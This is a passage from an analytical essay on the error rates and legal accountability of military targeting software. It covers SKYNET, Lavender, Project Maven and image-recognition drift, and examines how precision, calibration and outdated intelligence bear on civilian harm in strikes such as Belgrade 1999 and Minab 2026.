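Even these low rates produce large numbers, since 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out, and 0.008% is 4,400. The slides don't estimate how many couriers there were, so the table uses three assumed numbers.

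| Couriers among 55 million phones | Correct flags at 50% recall | Precision if f is 0.18% | Precision if f is 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

At the higher rate, there would have to be 198,000 couriers for half of the flags to be right. Yet even at that rate, the model is about 278 times as likely to flag a courier's phone as anyone else's, compared with 90 times for the system in the first section's example.

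### What seven phones can prove

The error rates are uncertain. The model presumably found three or four of the seven held-back pairs, since half of seven is not a whole number. With so few pairs, its true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. If the analysts measured the 0.008% rate on 100,000 phones, it represents eight phones.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports two criticisms from Patrick Ball, a data scientist and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. There were very few known terrorists to learn from, and if the NSA trained and tested the model on the same records, the assessment was worthless. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the analysts did hold back each courier in turn. However, the slides leave unclear whether the 100,000 random phones in the training data also supplied the false-positive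 rate. If they did, the model could have memorised them, and the rate for the other 55 million phones would be higher. Similarly, if one courier used two of the seven pairs, holding back one would leave his habits in the training data.

The analysts ran the model on all 55 million phones and examined the 500 with the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. This is evidence that the model found a real pattern, although a monitored phone does not necessarily belong to a courier. Some of the 21 may also have come from the intelligence reports that the analysts had added to the training data.

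One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. Some accounts overstate this result by ranking him first among all 55 million phones. The result still shows a weakness in the profile, because a reporter who covers militants may travel the same routes as their couriers and visit some of the same people. The slide gives his number in a US database of terrorism suspects but also notes that he works for Al Jazeera, so the analysts had the information that innocently explained the match.

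None of this shows that a SKYNET score ever led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how the NSA's results fed into targeting. The article itself considers it unlikely that officials selected targets with such a program alone. The second set of slides supports that view, since it lists the courier models as one input among many and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. A courier may also be more useful alive, because he can lead the people tracking him to a commander. The 99,000 figure is therefore best understood as the number of people the model would wrongly flag at one setting, not the number in danger of attack.

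### Which behaviour makes a person a lawful target

The United States did attack people in Pakistan and elsewhere for how they behaved, in what it called signature strikes. Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, examines these attacks on men whose identities the attacker did not know but who had characteristics associated with terrorist activity. The UCLA International Institute (2013) reports a lecture in which Heller reduced the legal problem to two questions. Would the signature, if true, be enough to make the person a lawful target? And was there enough evidence that the person really fitted it? He applied them to several of the 14 or more signatures that the United States had reportedly used:

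| Signature | Heller's assessment |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate, though merely being armed is not |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but a mainly civilian compound only during military use |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never adequate |
| Consorting with known militants | Never adequate |
| Travelling by truck in an armed group in an area under al-Qaeda's control | Never adequate |
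| Facilitating terrorism | Adequate for guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting, but not for recruiting, financing, or feeding and lodging fighters |

A courier could fall on either side of the last row, depending on whether he carries ammunition or money. Phone records can show that somebody travels from Peshawar to Lahore every week, but not what he carries. Even if SKYNET had identified couriers without error, it would therefore not have established whether they were lawful targets.

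The signature based on age and sex is also very weak statistically. If it covers every militant and a quarter of all civilians, it is only four times as likely to flag a militant as a civilian. Where one person in 70 is a militant, about one flag in 18 would be correct. The attacker's own records might not show this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Under that rule, nearly every adult man killed counts as a correct identification, so measured precision will be close to 100% however many of them were civilians.

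Heller also doubted that the United States had good enough evidence. He argued that confirming someone's membership in an armed group takes observation over time, with intercepted communications and human sources, and that the United States was unlikely to have either in Pakistan's tribal areas. The SKYNET slides, which became public two years later, weaken part of this argument because the NSA was acquiring call records from major Pakistani telephone companies. But those records contain movements and contacts, and Heller considers contact with militants one of the inadequate signatures.

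### What the officers said about Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They served in the war that followed the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza. According to the officers, the Lavender system processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

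About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. Officers said that from then on they treated a mark as an order and did not have to examine the data behind it. For people marked as junior militants, they spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, because the armed wings have no women. Even if half of the people wrongly marked were women, removing them would raise precision only from 90% to about 95%.

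Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) adds technical detail from a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool for finding "new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give the software examples of known members of a group and a large pool of people whose status is unknown. The software then looks for people in the pool who resemble the known members. SKYNET's design was similar, since the analysts assumed that the owners of the random phones were innocent.

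This method makes the choice of examples very important. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry among its examples. A model trained on rescue workers' phone data will tend to mark other people who communicate like rescue workers. A senior officer said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the examples probably also included too few of these people, whom the army now wanted to find.

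The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said, "This is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." It told Abraham that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. To reconcile the accounts, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the military is describing the tool's purpose, while the officers are describing how people used it under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

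Elliott's own evidence of haste is less convincing. The air force reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, which he considers too many for proper review. But according to Abraham, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists more than a week later, and many of the early targets were probably places that Israel already had on file. A former US military lawyer replied to Elliott that lawyers need not review every target file, and warned against relying on anonymous sources. That warning is fair for the 90% figure and the 20-second reviews, which depend on the word of anonymous officers. There is better evidence that a tool for scoring people exists, because a serving officer described one in public before the war.

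### What the 90% measures

If the officers' account is right, 90% is an estimate of precision, because the staff checked people whom Lavender had already marked. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. Chance error is a minor concern, because with a sample of 300 people, the true figure for the whole list would probably be between 86% and 93%.

If 90% precision held across all 37,000 marks, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. That is about 0.16% of the Gazans who did not belong to either armed wing, close to SKYNET's false-positive rate of 0.18%. The two systems differ so much in precision mainly because of the base rate. Lavender's 33,300 correct marks would be one person in 69 in Gaza, while 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones would be one in 55,000.

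The 90% accuracy figure probably does not apply to all 37,000 people on the list. That would require the armed wings to have had at least 33,300 members. If they had 30,000, no list of 37,000 could be more than about 81% accurate. The length of the list also depended on the score threshold, which officers changed. The senior officer said that they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough, they attacked people with lower scores. Abraham does not report which threshold applied to the sample.

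Lowering a threshold adds people whose scores are weaker evidence of membership. Suppose the threshold used for the sample marked 20,000 people, of whom 90% were members, and a lower one added 17,000, of whom 60% were. Precision over the whole list would fall to 76%, and the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 8,800. The army could still truthfully report that precision in its sample was 90%.

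The figure also depends on what counted as a right answer. In one passage Abraham describes the sample as testing whether people belonged to Hamas, and in another he writes that 10% of those marked were not in its armed wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran a government with police officers and clerks. If the checkers accepted 90 of every 100 people marked, but 15 of those 90 held only civilian posts, then 75% of the people marked would be fighters. The officers also said that the army at times used a broader definition of an operative, and that Lavender then marked police and civil defence workers. A checker using the broader definition would have counted them as correct.

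The evidence the checkers used is also unknown. If they looked at the same phone records as the software, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes, much as the Patriot sites in Iraq confirmed one another's false reports.

### Phones that change hands

Lavender identified people partly through their phones. The senior officer said most of its errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. This is concept shift, because the phone sends the same signals and remains linked to the same name, but someone else is using it. If one in ten marked phones passed to a civilian after the sample was taken, a precision of 90% would fall to 81%, even if the threshold and the definition stayed the same.

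War may also have made the features less informative. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender and suggests repeatedly changing phones or addresses as a sign of militancy. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether Lavender used those signs. Moving house three times in a month is unusual in peacetime but normal among displaced families, so if Lavender did use them, its false-positive rate should have risen sharply in October 2023, when Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza.

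A correct mark could still lead to a mistaken strike. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered a family home. One source described a man who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. Two other families were inside. In Sari's terms, individuation failed because nobody confirmed that the man was still in the building.

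Post-strike checks could have shown how often such things happened. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. The officers told Abraham that the army dropped these checks for junior targets to save time, and Sylvia (2025) lists their absence among the main concerns about Israel's targeting tools. Without them, the army had no routine way to discover that a figure from the second week of the war was out of date.

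### Membership, doubt and the duty to check

Lavender's stated target class is closer to what the law permits than SKYNET's. Many states hold that members of an armed group's military wing, like enemy soldiers, are lawful targets at any time. The ICRC takes the narrower view that this applies only to members whose continuous function is to fight. On either view, civil defence workers are civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, so the loose training labels matter more than the decision to predict membership. A Just Security article raises the concern that software that scores people's associations will gradually replace the legal test of what a person has done with one based on whom they know.

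Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that scoring a whole population presumes people to be targets, when the law presumes them to be civilians. Scoring alone does not reverse the legal presumption, since a low score is evidence that someone is a civilian. The presumption is lost when officers treat a high score as conclusive. One source told Abraham that they attacked even when unsure that the machine was right about a person, because they knew that it was right statistically. But accuracy on average does not remove the doubt about a particular person. In the example above, the people added by the lower threshold had a 60% chance of being members, and for those closest to the threshold the chance might have been below 50%.

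How much doubt the law tolerates is unsettled. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities generally reflect customary law, according to a Just Security article on Israeli targeted killing. The presumption of civilian status is among the more disputed of these rules. Until it revised its law of war manual in 2023, the Pentagon denied there that the presumption was part of customary law, and the ICRC has found hardly any state practice on doubt in non-international conflicts. Under Norway's more-likely-than-not standard, a mark that really was 90% reliable would pass easily.

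The duty to take feasible precautions is a more serious problem for the practice the officers describe. One of them defended the short reviews by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. His defence implies that checking was possible. A junior militant asleep at home is also rarely an urgent target. Another officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That view has some merit, but selecting targets more calmly doesn't remove the need to check them.

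The resulting attacks are harder to call indiscriminate. Each was aimed at a named man in a particular house, which fits the traditional meaning of a specific objective better than a Harpy's search for any radar of a certain type. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate", which is clearly right if the threshold is so low that every man is marked. But at the error rates the officers reported, the stronger charge is that the army failed to verify its targets. The officers also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so bombing a whole building to kill one raises a separate question of proportionality.

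### Who answers for the threshold

Human Rights Watch shares the common view that decision-support software is not a weapon, but adds that the law of armed conflict still governs how people use it. The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons therefore does not apply to Lavender itself, and a court would have to judge the attacks that relied on it.

Just Security sees no particular reason for the law to treat a program like SKYNET differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. The comparison holds for a single report, but the two work on very different scales. At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, an informant who considered 50 innocent neighbours would be unlikely to name any of them, while software applied to 55 million phones would wrongly flag 99,000. Judging attacks one at a time can hide this difference, because an attack on one wrong house may look like an honest mistake even if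 the policy behind it made thousands of such mistakes predictable.

Investigators can also attribute an error to people without examining how software shaped their decision. After a US strike on a school in Iran, internal investigators reportedly found that outdated data had led to the school being identified as a military base, and blamed human error rather than the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether human error and technology can be separated so clearly, because targeting software influences how people process intelligence.

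Article 57 binds planners, who can reasonably include the officer who sets a threshold. Lowering the threshold by a few points can add thousands of people to a list, which affects who dies more than most individual approvals do. That officer can also order a new sample, unlike an analyst with 20 seconds. Bans on autonomous weapons aimed at people would not cover this decision, which is one reason some campaigners also want to halt AI target recommendation.

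## Image recognition in new conditions: the US Air Force test and Project Maven

The 90% figure for Lavender came from one check early in a war, and nobody outside the Israeli military knows how long it stayed accurate. Software that recognises weapons and vehicles in images has a similar problem, because engineers measure its accuracy on one set of pictures and an army then uses it with a different sensor, in different weather or in another country.

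### The Air Force's 90%

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set of data.

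The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured accuracy, so the two numbers do not show accuracy falling from 90% to 25%. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong". He gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, in which the program reportedly did well.

He also didn't explain what counted as a right answer, so the figure does not show whether the program overlooked missiles or mistook other things for them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so no one can tell which change lowered the program's accuracy. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in public aerial benchmarks, which show that accuracy falls in new regions but cannot be used to isolate the causes.

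Simpson blamed the training data. An air force cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, whereas a carmaker whose software fails on some street can send more cameras there.

### What Project Maven's 60% measured

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. It now also analyses satellite and radar images, and a platform built by Palantir displays the results to the people who choose targets, which makes Maven a decision-support system.

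Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, relays that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow. Military Times instead attributes the drop to bad weather or poor visibility in general, and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) places it in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Snow seems more likely, because the newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

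Identifying a tank 60% of the time seems to describe recall, the share of actual tanks that the system finds. If so, Maven missed 70% of tanks in snow, instead of 40%. The danger to civilians comes from false positives, which these figures do not measure. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that in the project's early days, more than half of its detections were wrong.

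These numbers are also old, and Maven's developers have repeatedly improved it. In its first field trial, in 2017, the software's share of correct identifications rose from about 60% to about 80% after little more than a week of updates, according to a report reposted by UAS Vision. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered satellite images, retrained the algorithms overnight and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. By May, Kraus writes, the Americans were frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on their busiest day they passed on 267.

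Nearly everything in that column was military, which made it convenient training material but probably did little to help the software recognise civilian vehicles, such as Ukrainian delivery lorries, in snow. Retraining of this kind can restore recall quickly while leaving the false-positive rate unknown.

### How much of a vehicle's image is the vehicle

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows in more detail what can go wrong. Shaya used 97,375 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained an image-recognition network on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the same types at a factory, in a city and in woodland. To find out what the network relied on, Shaya repeated the experiment with everything except the vehicle blacked out, and again with only the vehicle blacked out.

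| What the network saw | Correct in familiar terrain | Correct in new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar terrain, the network identified the vehicle from the background alone three times out of four, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because it could learn differences in the ground around each type. In new terrain, the background misled the network, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points. Accuracy was still less than a third of what it had been in familiar terrain, so the background was only part of the problem.

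This also weakens an older result. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya blacked out the middle of each image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and a network still scored 73%. A reviewer who saw only the 99% score could not tell how much the network relied on the ground around the vehicles.

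Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly. Shaya gave each network the same number of training images and varied the angle from which the radar looked down. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. The same effect may have reduced accuracy in the Air Force program, which went from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one.

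Shaya's most worrying finding for civilians is that adding training images for only some types of vehicle can make the network worse at recognising the others. With a 45-degree gap for every type, the network recognised 22.4% of the images. When most types had training images from the new angle and a few did not, recognition of those few fell to 9%, and the network mostly assigned their images to the types it had seen from that angle. If an army collects overhead images of enemy tanks but not of a local model of lorry, the software may therefore become more likely to call the lorry a tank, even though the army has only added correct data. This is an inference, because all the vehicles in the experiment were civilian, but it is a good reason to collect images of civilian vehicles as carefully as images of targets.

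Shaya's percentages do not apply directly to weapons. Choosing among 40 types is harder than separating tanks from everything else, and confusing two models of van would not matter legally. A larger network might also do better, although one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

On false alarms, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) is closer to the legal question. It tested software that finds drones in thermal images. On one collection of images, 3% of the detections were wrong when the software had been trained on images from the same collection, and 76% were wrong when it had been trained on images from another.

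Some test scores would not reveal an error that matters in law. The military study *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses and tanks into a single class, "vehicle", to evaluate software trained on civilian images. That is sensible for measuring detection, but software that could not distinguish a bus from a tank could still score 100%.

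### Why confidence stops matching accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can usually achieve this by comparing the classifier's confidence with its accuracy on labelled test images and rescaling the confidence scores to match.

Most networks compute a score for each class and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, confidence in the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Calibration shows only that nine in ten of the test images with that difference belonged to the first class. An unfamiliar shadow in an overhead picture may produce the same difference, and the formula will still give 90%. An object of a type missing from the training data also gets percentages that add up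 to 100, because the network can only divide them among the classes it was trained on.

The Air Force result is therefore a problem for Sari's proposal that a weapon respect the legal rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is below a set threshold. A program that reports 90% confidence when it is right 25% of the time will exceed most reasonable thresholds. The threshold protects civilians only if the engineers calibrated it under conditions like those of the attack.

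### Correcting for a change that somebody understands

Engineers can sometimes correct the figures without collecting new labels by giving old test results more or less weight. The right correction depends on what changed.

A system calibrated on a test where half of the vehicles were tanks might report 90% confidence that a vehicle is a tank, or odds of nine to one. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds before looking at the vehicle are 1 to 99 instead of even. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09 to one, which is a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that only the mix of vehicles has changed, so that tanks and other vehicles each look as they did in the test.

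It also requires the new base rate, b, which an army can estimate from unlabelled images. If the system flags a share q of everything it sees, then q = b·r + (1−b)·f, and rearranging gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the system from the first section's example, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, flags 189 of 10,000 vehicles on a road. The formula gives a base rate of 1% without anyone inspecting the vehicles, and at that rate 48% of the system's flags are correct.

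A change in the images themselves needs a different correction. Suppose a test used 900 daytime images, on which the software was right 95% of the time, and 100 images taken at dusk, on which it was right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 91.5%. If 70% of the images in actual use are taken at dusk, each dusk image in the test should get a weight of 7 and each daytime image a weight of one-third. The estimated accuracy then falls to 70.5%.

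This correction assumes that an image with a given appearance is as likely to show a tank as it was before, and that the test included every condition that matters. The test had no night images, so reweighting cannot produce an estimate for night. Because the result now depends so heavily on the 100 dusk images, the 1,000 test images provide only about as much certainty as 200 equally weighted ones.

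### A guaranteed error rate and its conditions

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It is attractive for weapons because a system could hold fire unless the set contained only "tank".

The method works with any classifier. An engineer takes, for example, 99 labelled images that were not used in training and gives each a strangeness score, such as one minus the software's confidence in the correct label. The 90th-lowest score becomes the limit. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the limit. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that this score is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the correct label.

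The guarantee is an average over all images, which is not what a commander needs. Imagine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. The method returns a set containing only "tank" for 90 of the tanks and for 100 civilian vehicles. Its sets correctly include "civilian" for the other civilian vehicles but omit "tank" for the other ten tanks. The sets are right 98.9% of the time, well above the guaranteed 90%, yet if the weapon fired at every vehicle labelled only "tank", more than half of its shots would hit civilian vehicles.

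An engineer can avoid this by setting the limit with images of civilian vehicles alone. The guarantee then caps the share of civilian vehicles whose set omits "civilian", and so caps the false-positive rate. With n images, the lowest cap the method can guarantee without always including "civilian" is 1/(n + 1). The earlier example of a busy road required a rate of one in 10,000, which would take 9,999 images of civilian vehicles to guarantee.

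Either version loses its guarantee when the new images no longer resemble those used to set the limit, because a new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If snow pushes 60% of tanks above the limit, the sets will omit the right answer for 60% of tanks, although the documented rate is still 10%. The share of sets that contain the right answer can fall no lower than 90% minus D, where D measures how far the new joint distribution of images and labels differs from the old one, from zero if they are identical to one if they have nothing in common. But nobody can measure D without labels from the new setting. Weighting the old images can restore the guarantee, but only under the same assumptions as in the dusk example.

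### What drift detectors catch

A drift detector compares incoming data with the data from testing and raises an alarm when they differ. It needs no labels. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried several on aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks to recognise types of landscape. The networks were right about 98% of the time on photographs from the collection used for training, and between 84% and 93% on photographs from two others.

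Detectors that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with the original collection generally worked better with larger batches, though one was reliable even with 16. Detectors that judged a single photograph performed poorly. In one experiment, when set to catch 95% of the photographs from a new collection, they also wrongly flagged at least 83% of the ordinary ones.

That difference matters more for some systems than for others. A program that searches satellite images can collect 64 images before anyone acts on its results. An autonomous weapon deciding whether to strike one lorry can observe only that lorry, and 64 video frames of it provide far fewer than 64 independent observations.

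Batch detectors also miss some changes. If one vehicle in 20 is a new type of bulldozer, a batch of 64 will contain about three, which may be too few to trigger an alarm but enough to cause mistaken strikes. No detector can pick up a change that leaves the images the same, such as soldiers leaving a hotel that looks the same from outside. An alarm also doesn't measure how much harm a change does. In the experiments by Almansour and Tonguz, one network lost less than five percentage points on one new collection and another lost nearly 14 on the other. An army could still treat an alarm as a reason to stop automatic engagements until somebody has checked.

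### Why new labels are necessary

On the road described earlier, the system flagged 189 of 10,000 vehicles. If the base-rate formula's assumptions hold, 100 of the vehicles are tanks and nearly half of the flags are right. A second road might have no tanks, but a construction project there has brought in bulldozers that look like tanks to the sensor. If the system again flags 189 vehicles, every flag is wrong. If the images from the two roads are alike, no calculation on the images alone can distinguish the roads, and the formula will give an estimate of 100 tanks for both.

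Without labels or an assumption about what has changed, precision on such a road could be anything from zero to 100%. Better software does not remove this limit, although using more kinds of sensor makes two such roads less likely to look the same. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add that repeated tuning for one test environment can worsen performance in others, even those in the training data.

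Checking a few labeled cases can reveal a large failure, although establishing that a false-positive rate is very low takes thousands. If the Air Force program had really been 90% accurate, the chance of its getting ten or fewer of 20 randomly chosen cases right would have been less than one in 100,000. At 25% accuracy, it would typically have got about five right. Finding out that software has stopped working therefore takes an afternoon, provided somebody knows independently what the objects were.

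Armed forces do not always keep the records this requires. In February 2024, American strikes in Iraq and Syria killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car that the Americans hit. An American official had said that Maven helped to find targets for the strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official meant. A military that cannot tell whether software contributed to a strike cannot count the resulting deaths when it measures the software's error rate.

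New labels also go out of date, which is one reason to repeat a weapon's legal review when the conditions of use change.

Deliberate deception makes old data even less useful. Weather follows patterns, so an engineer can collect images of snow before winter, but an enemy who hides equipment or puts out decoys can choose a change because it is new to the software. A test against last year's camouflage therefore can't guarantee an error rate for next year's. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

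### Comparing software with people

People also make mistakes in snow, and their 84% accuracy is far from perfect. Kraus reports that during one American raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Bloomberg figures contradict that as a general claim, at least for the software of the time, but software that is worse than people on average can still help them.

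Suppose analysts and software examine the same 1,000 tanks. The analysts find 840. If the software's misses are independent of theirs, it will find 60% of the other 160, and together they will find 936. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same snow-covered tanks. The combined list will also contain false positives from both, unless analysts check the software's additions. One officer described rapidly approving Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If analysts check that quickly, the combined list may be little more precise than the software's alone.

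A fair comparison would give people and software the same time and the same images, chosen at random from the place and season of use. The correct answers would have to come from another source, such as an inspection on the ground, because the images may have misled the analysts. The comparison would also have to report both missed targets and false alarms. Software that finds 95% of tanks but mistakes one lorry in 50 for a tank is much more dangerous on a busy road than an analyst who finds 84% and mistakes one lorry in 1,000. No public result for Maven meets these requirements. Current software could win such a comparison in familiar conditions, and perhaps in snow too, now that its developers have images of snow.

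The labels would also have to distinguish lawful targets from other vehicles. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and severed the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of vehicle recognition, the detection would count as a success whether or not the men were farm labourers.

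## Targets whose legal status changes: the Belgrade embassy and requisitioned vehicles

A building or vehicle can become a military objective, or stop being one, without looking any different. An attacker can also have recorded its status incorrectly from the start. In either case, software and crew may correctly recognise the building or vehicle and still attack a civilian object.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

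Late on 7 May 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. The weapons hit the building the crew had aimed at. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written in 2000 by a committee advising on whether to investigate the campaign, reconstructs the mistake mainly from American government accounts.

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav procurement directorate, which the CIA considered a legitimate target because it supported the military. The Americans knew its street address but had to find it on a map. An intelligence officer used two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None marked the directorate, and none accurately showed where the embassy then stood. The officer estimated the directorate's position with techniques from land navigation,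 in which soldiers locate an unknown point by drawing lines from known ones. These techniques are too imprecise to identify a single building in a city.

Staff then checked the target against military and intelligence databases. A correct entry for the embassy could have exposed the mistake, but none of the databases had one. Other reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with information an analyst had put into a database, a check the committee called a "circular process". One intelligence officer began to suspect that the directorate was somewhere else, but the warning never reached managers senior enough to stop the attack.

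More reviews of the same kind would not have helped, because reviewers who rely on the same faulty record share its errors. The Patriot sites in Iraq may have shared errors in this way. A last look from the aircraft would not have helped either, because the building below was the one in the crew's target folder.

The committee held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about possible targets. It found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but advised the prosecutor not to investigate. It said that the aircrew were not to blame for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible for wrong information they received from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the victims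 and their families.

That may be a fair answer about individual guilt, but the committee's advice does not settle whether the United States, as a state, failed to take feasible precautions. If commanders must have an effective intelligence system, they can hardly meet that duty with databases that nobody keeps current, whichever agency runs them. The committee also worked only from documents, and when the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms.

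### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Members of Congress cite a reported toll of 175, including 120 children, in an October letter to the Pentagon (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026).

The New York Times (2026) reports that the school is on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, and that its site was once part of their base. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target, and a preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to this outdated information. Satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds, so the label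 was about ten years out of date.

This change, unlike the embassy's, had left visible signs. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, a technology news site, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a note that never reached the people who needed it. CNN reported, in a story carried by the television station KEYT, that senior commanders in their hurry to supply targets bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's account is right, that conclusion has stronger support here than in the Belgrade case, because the commanders had a warning and could have checked.

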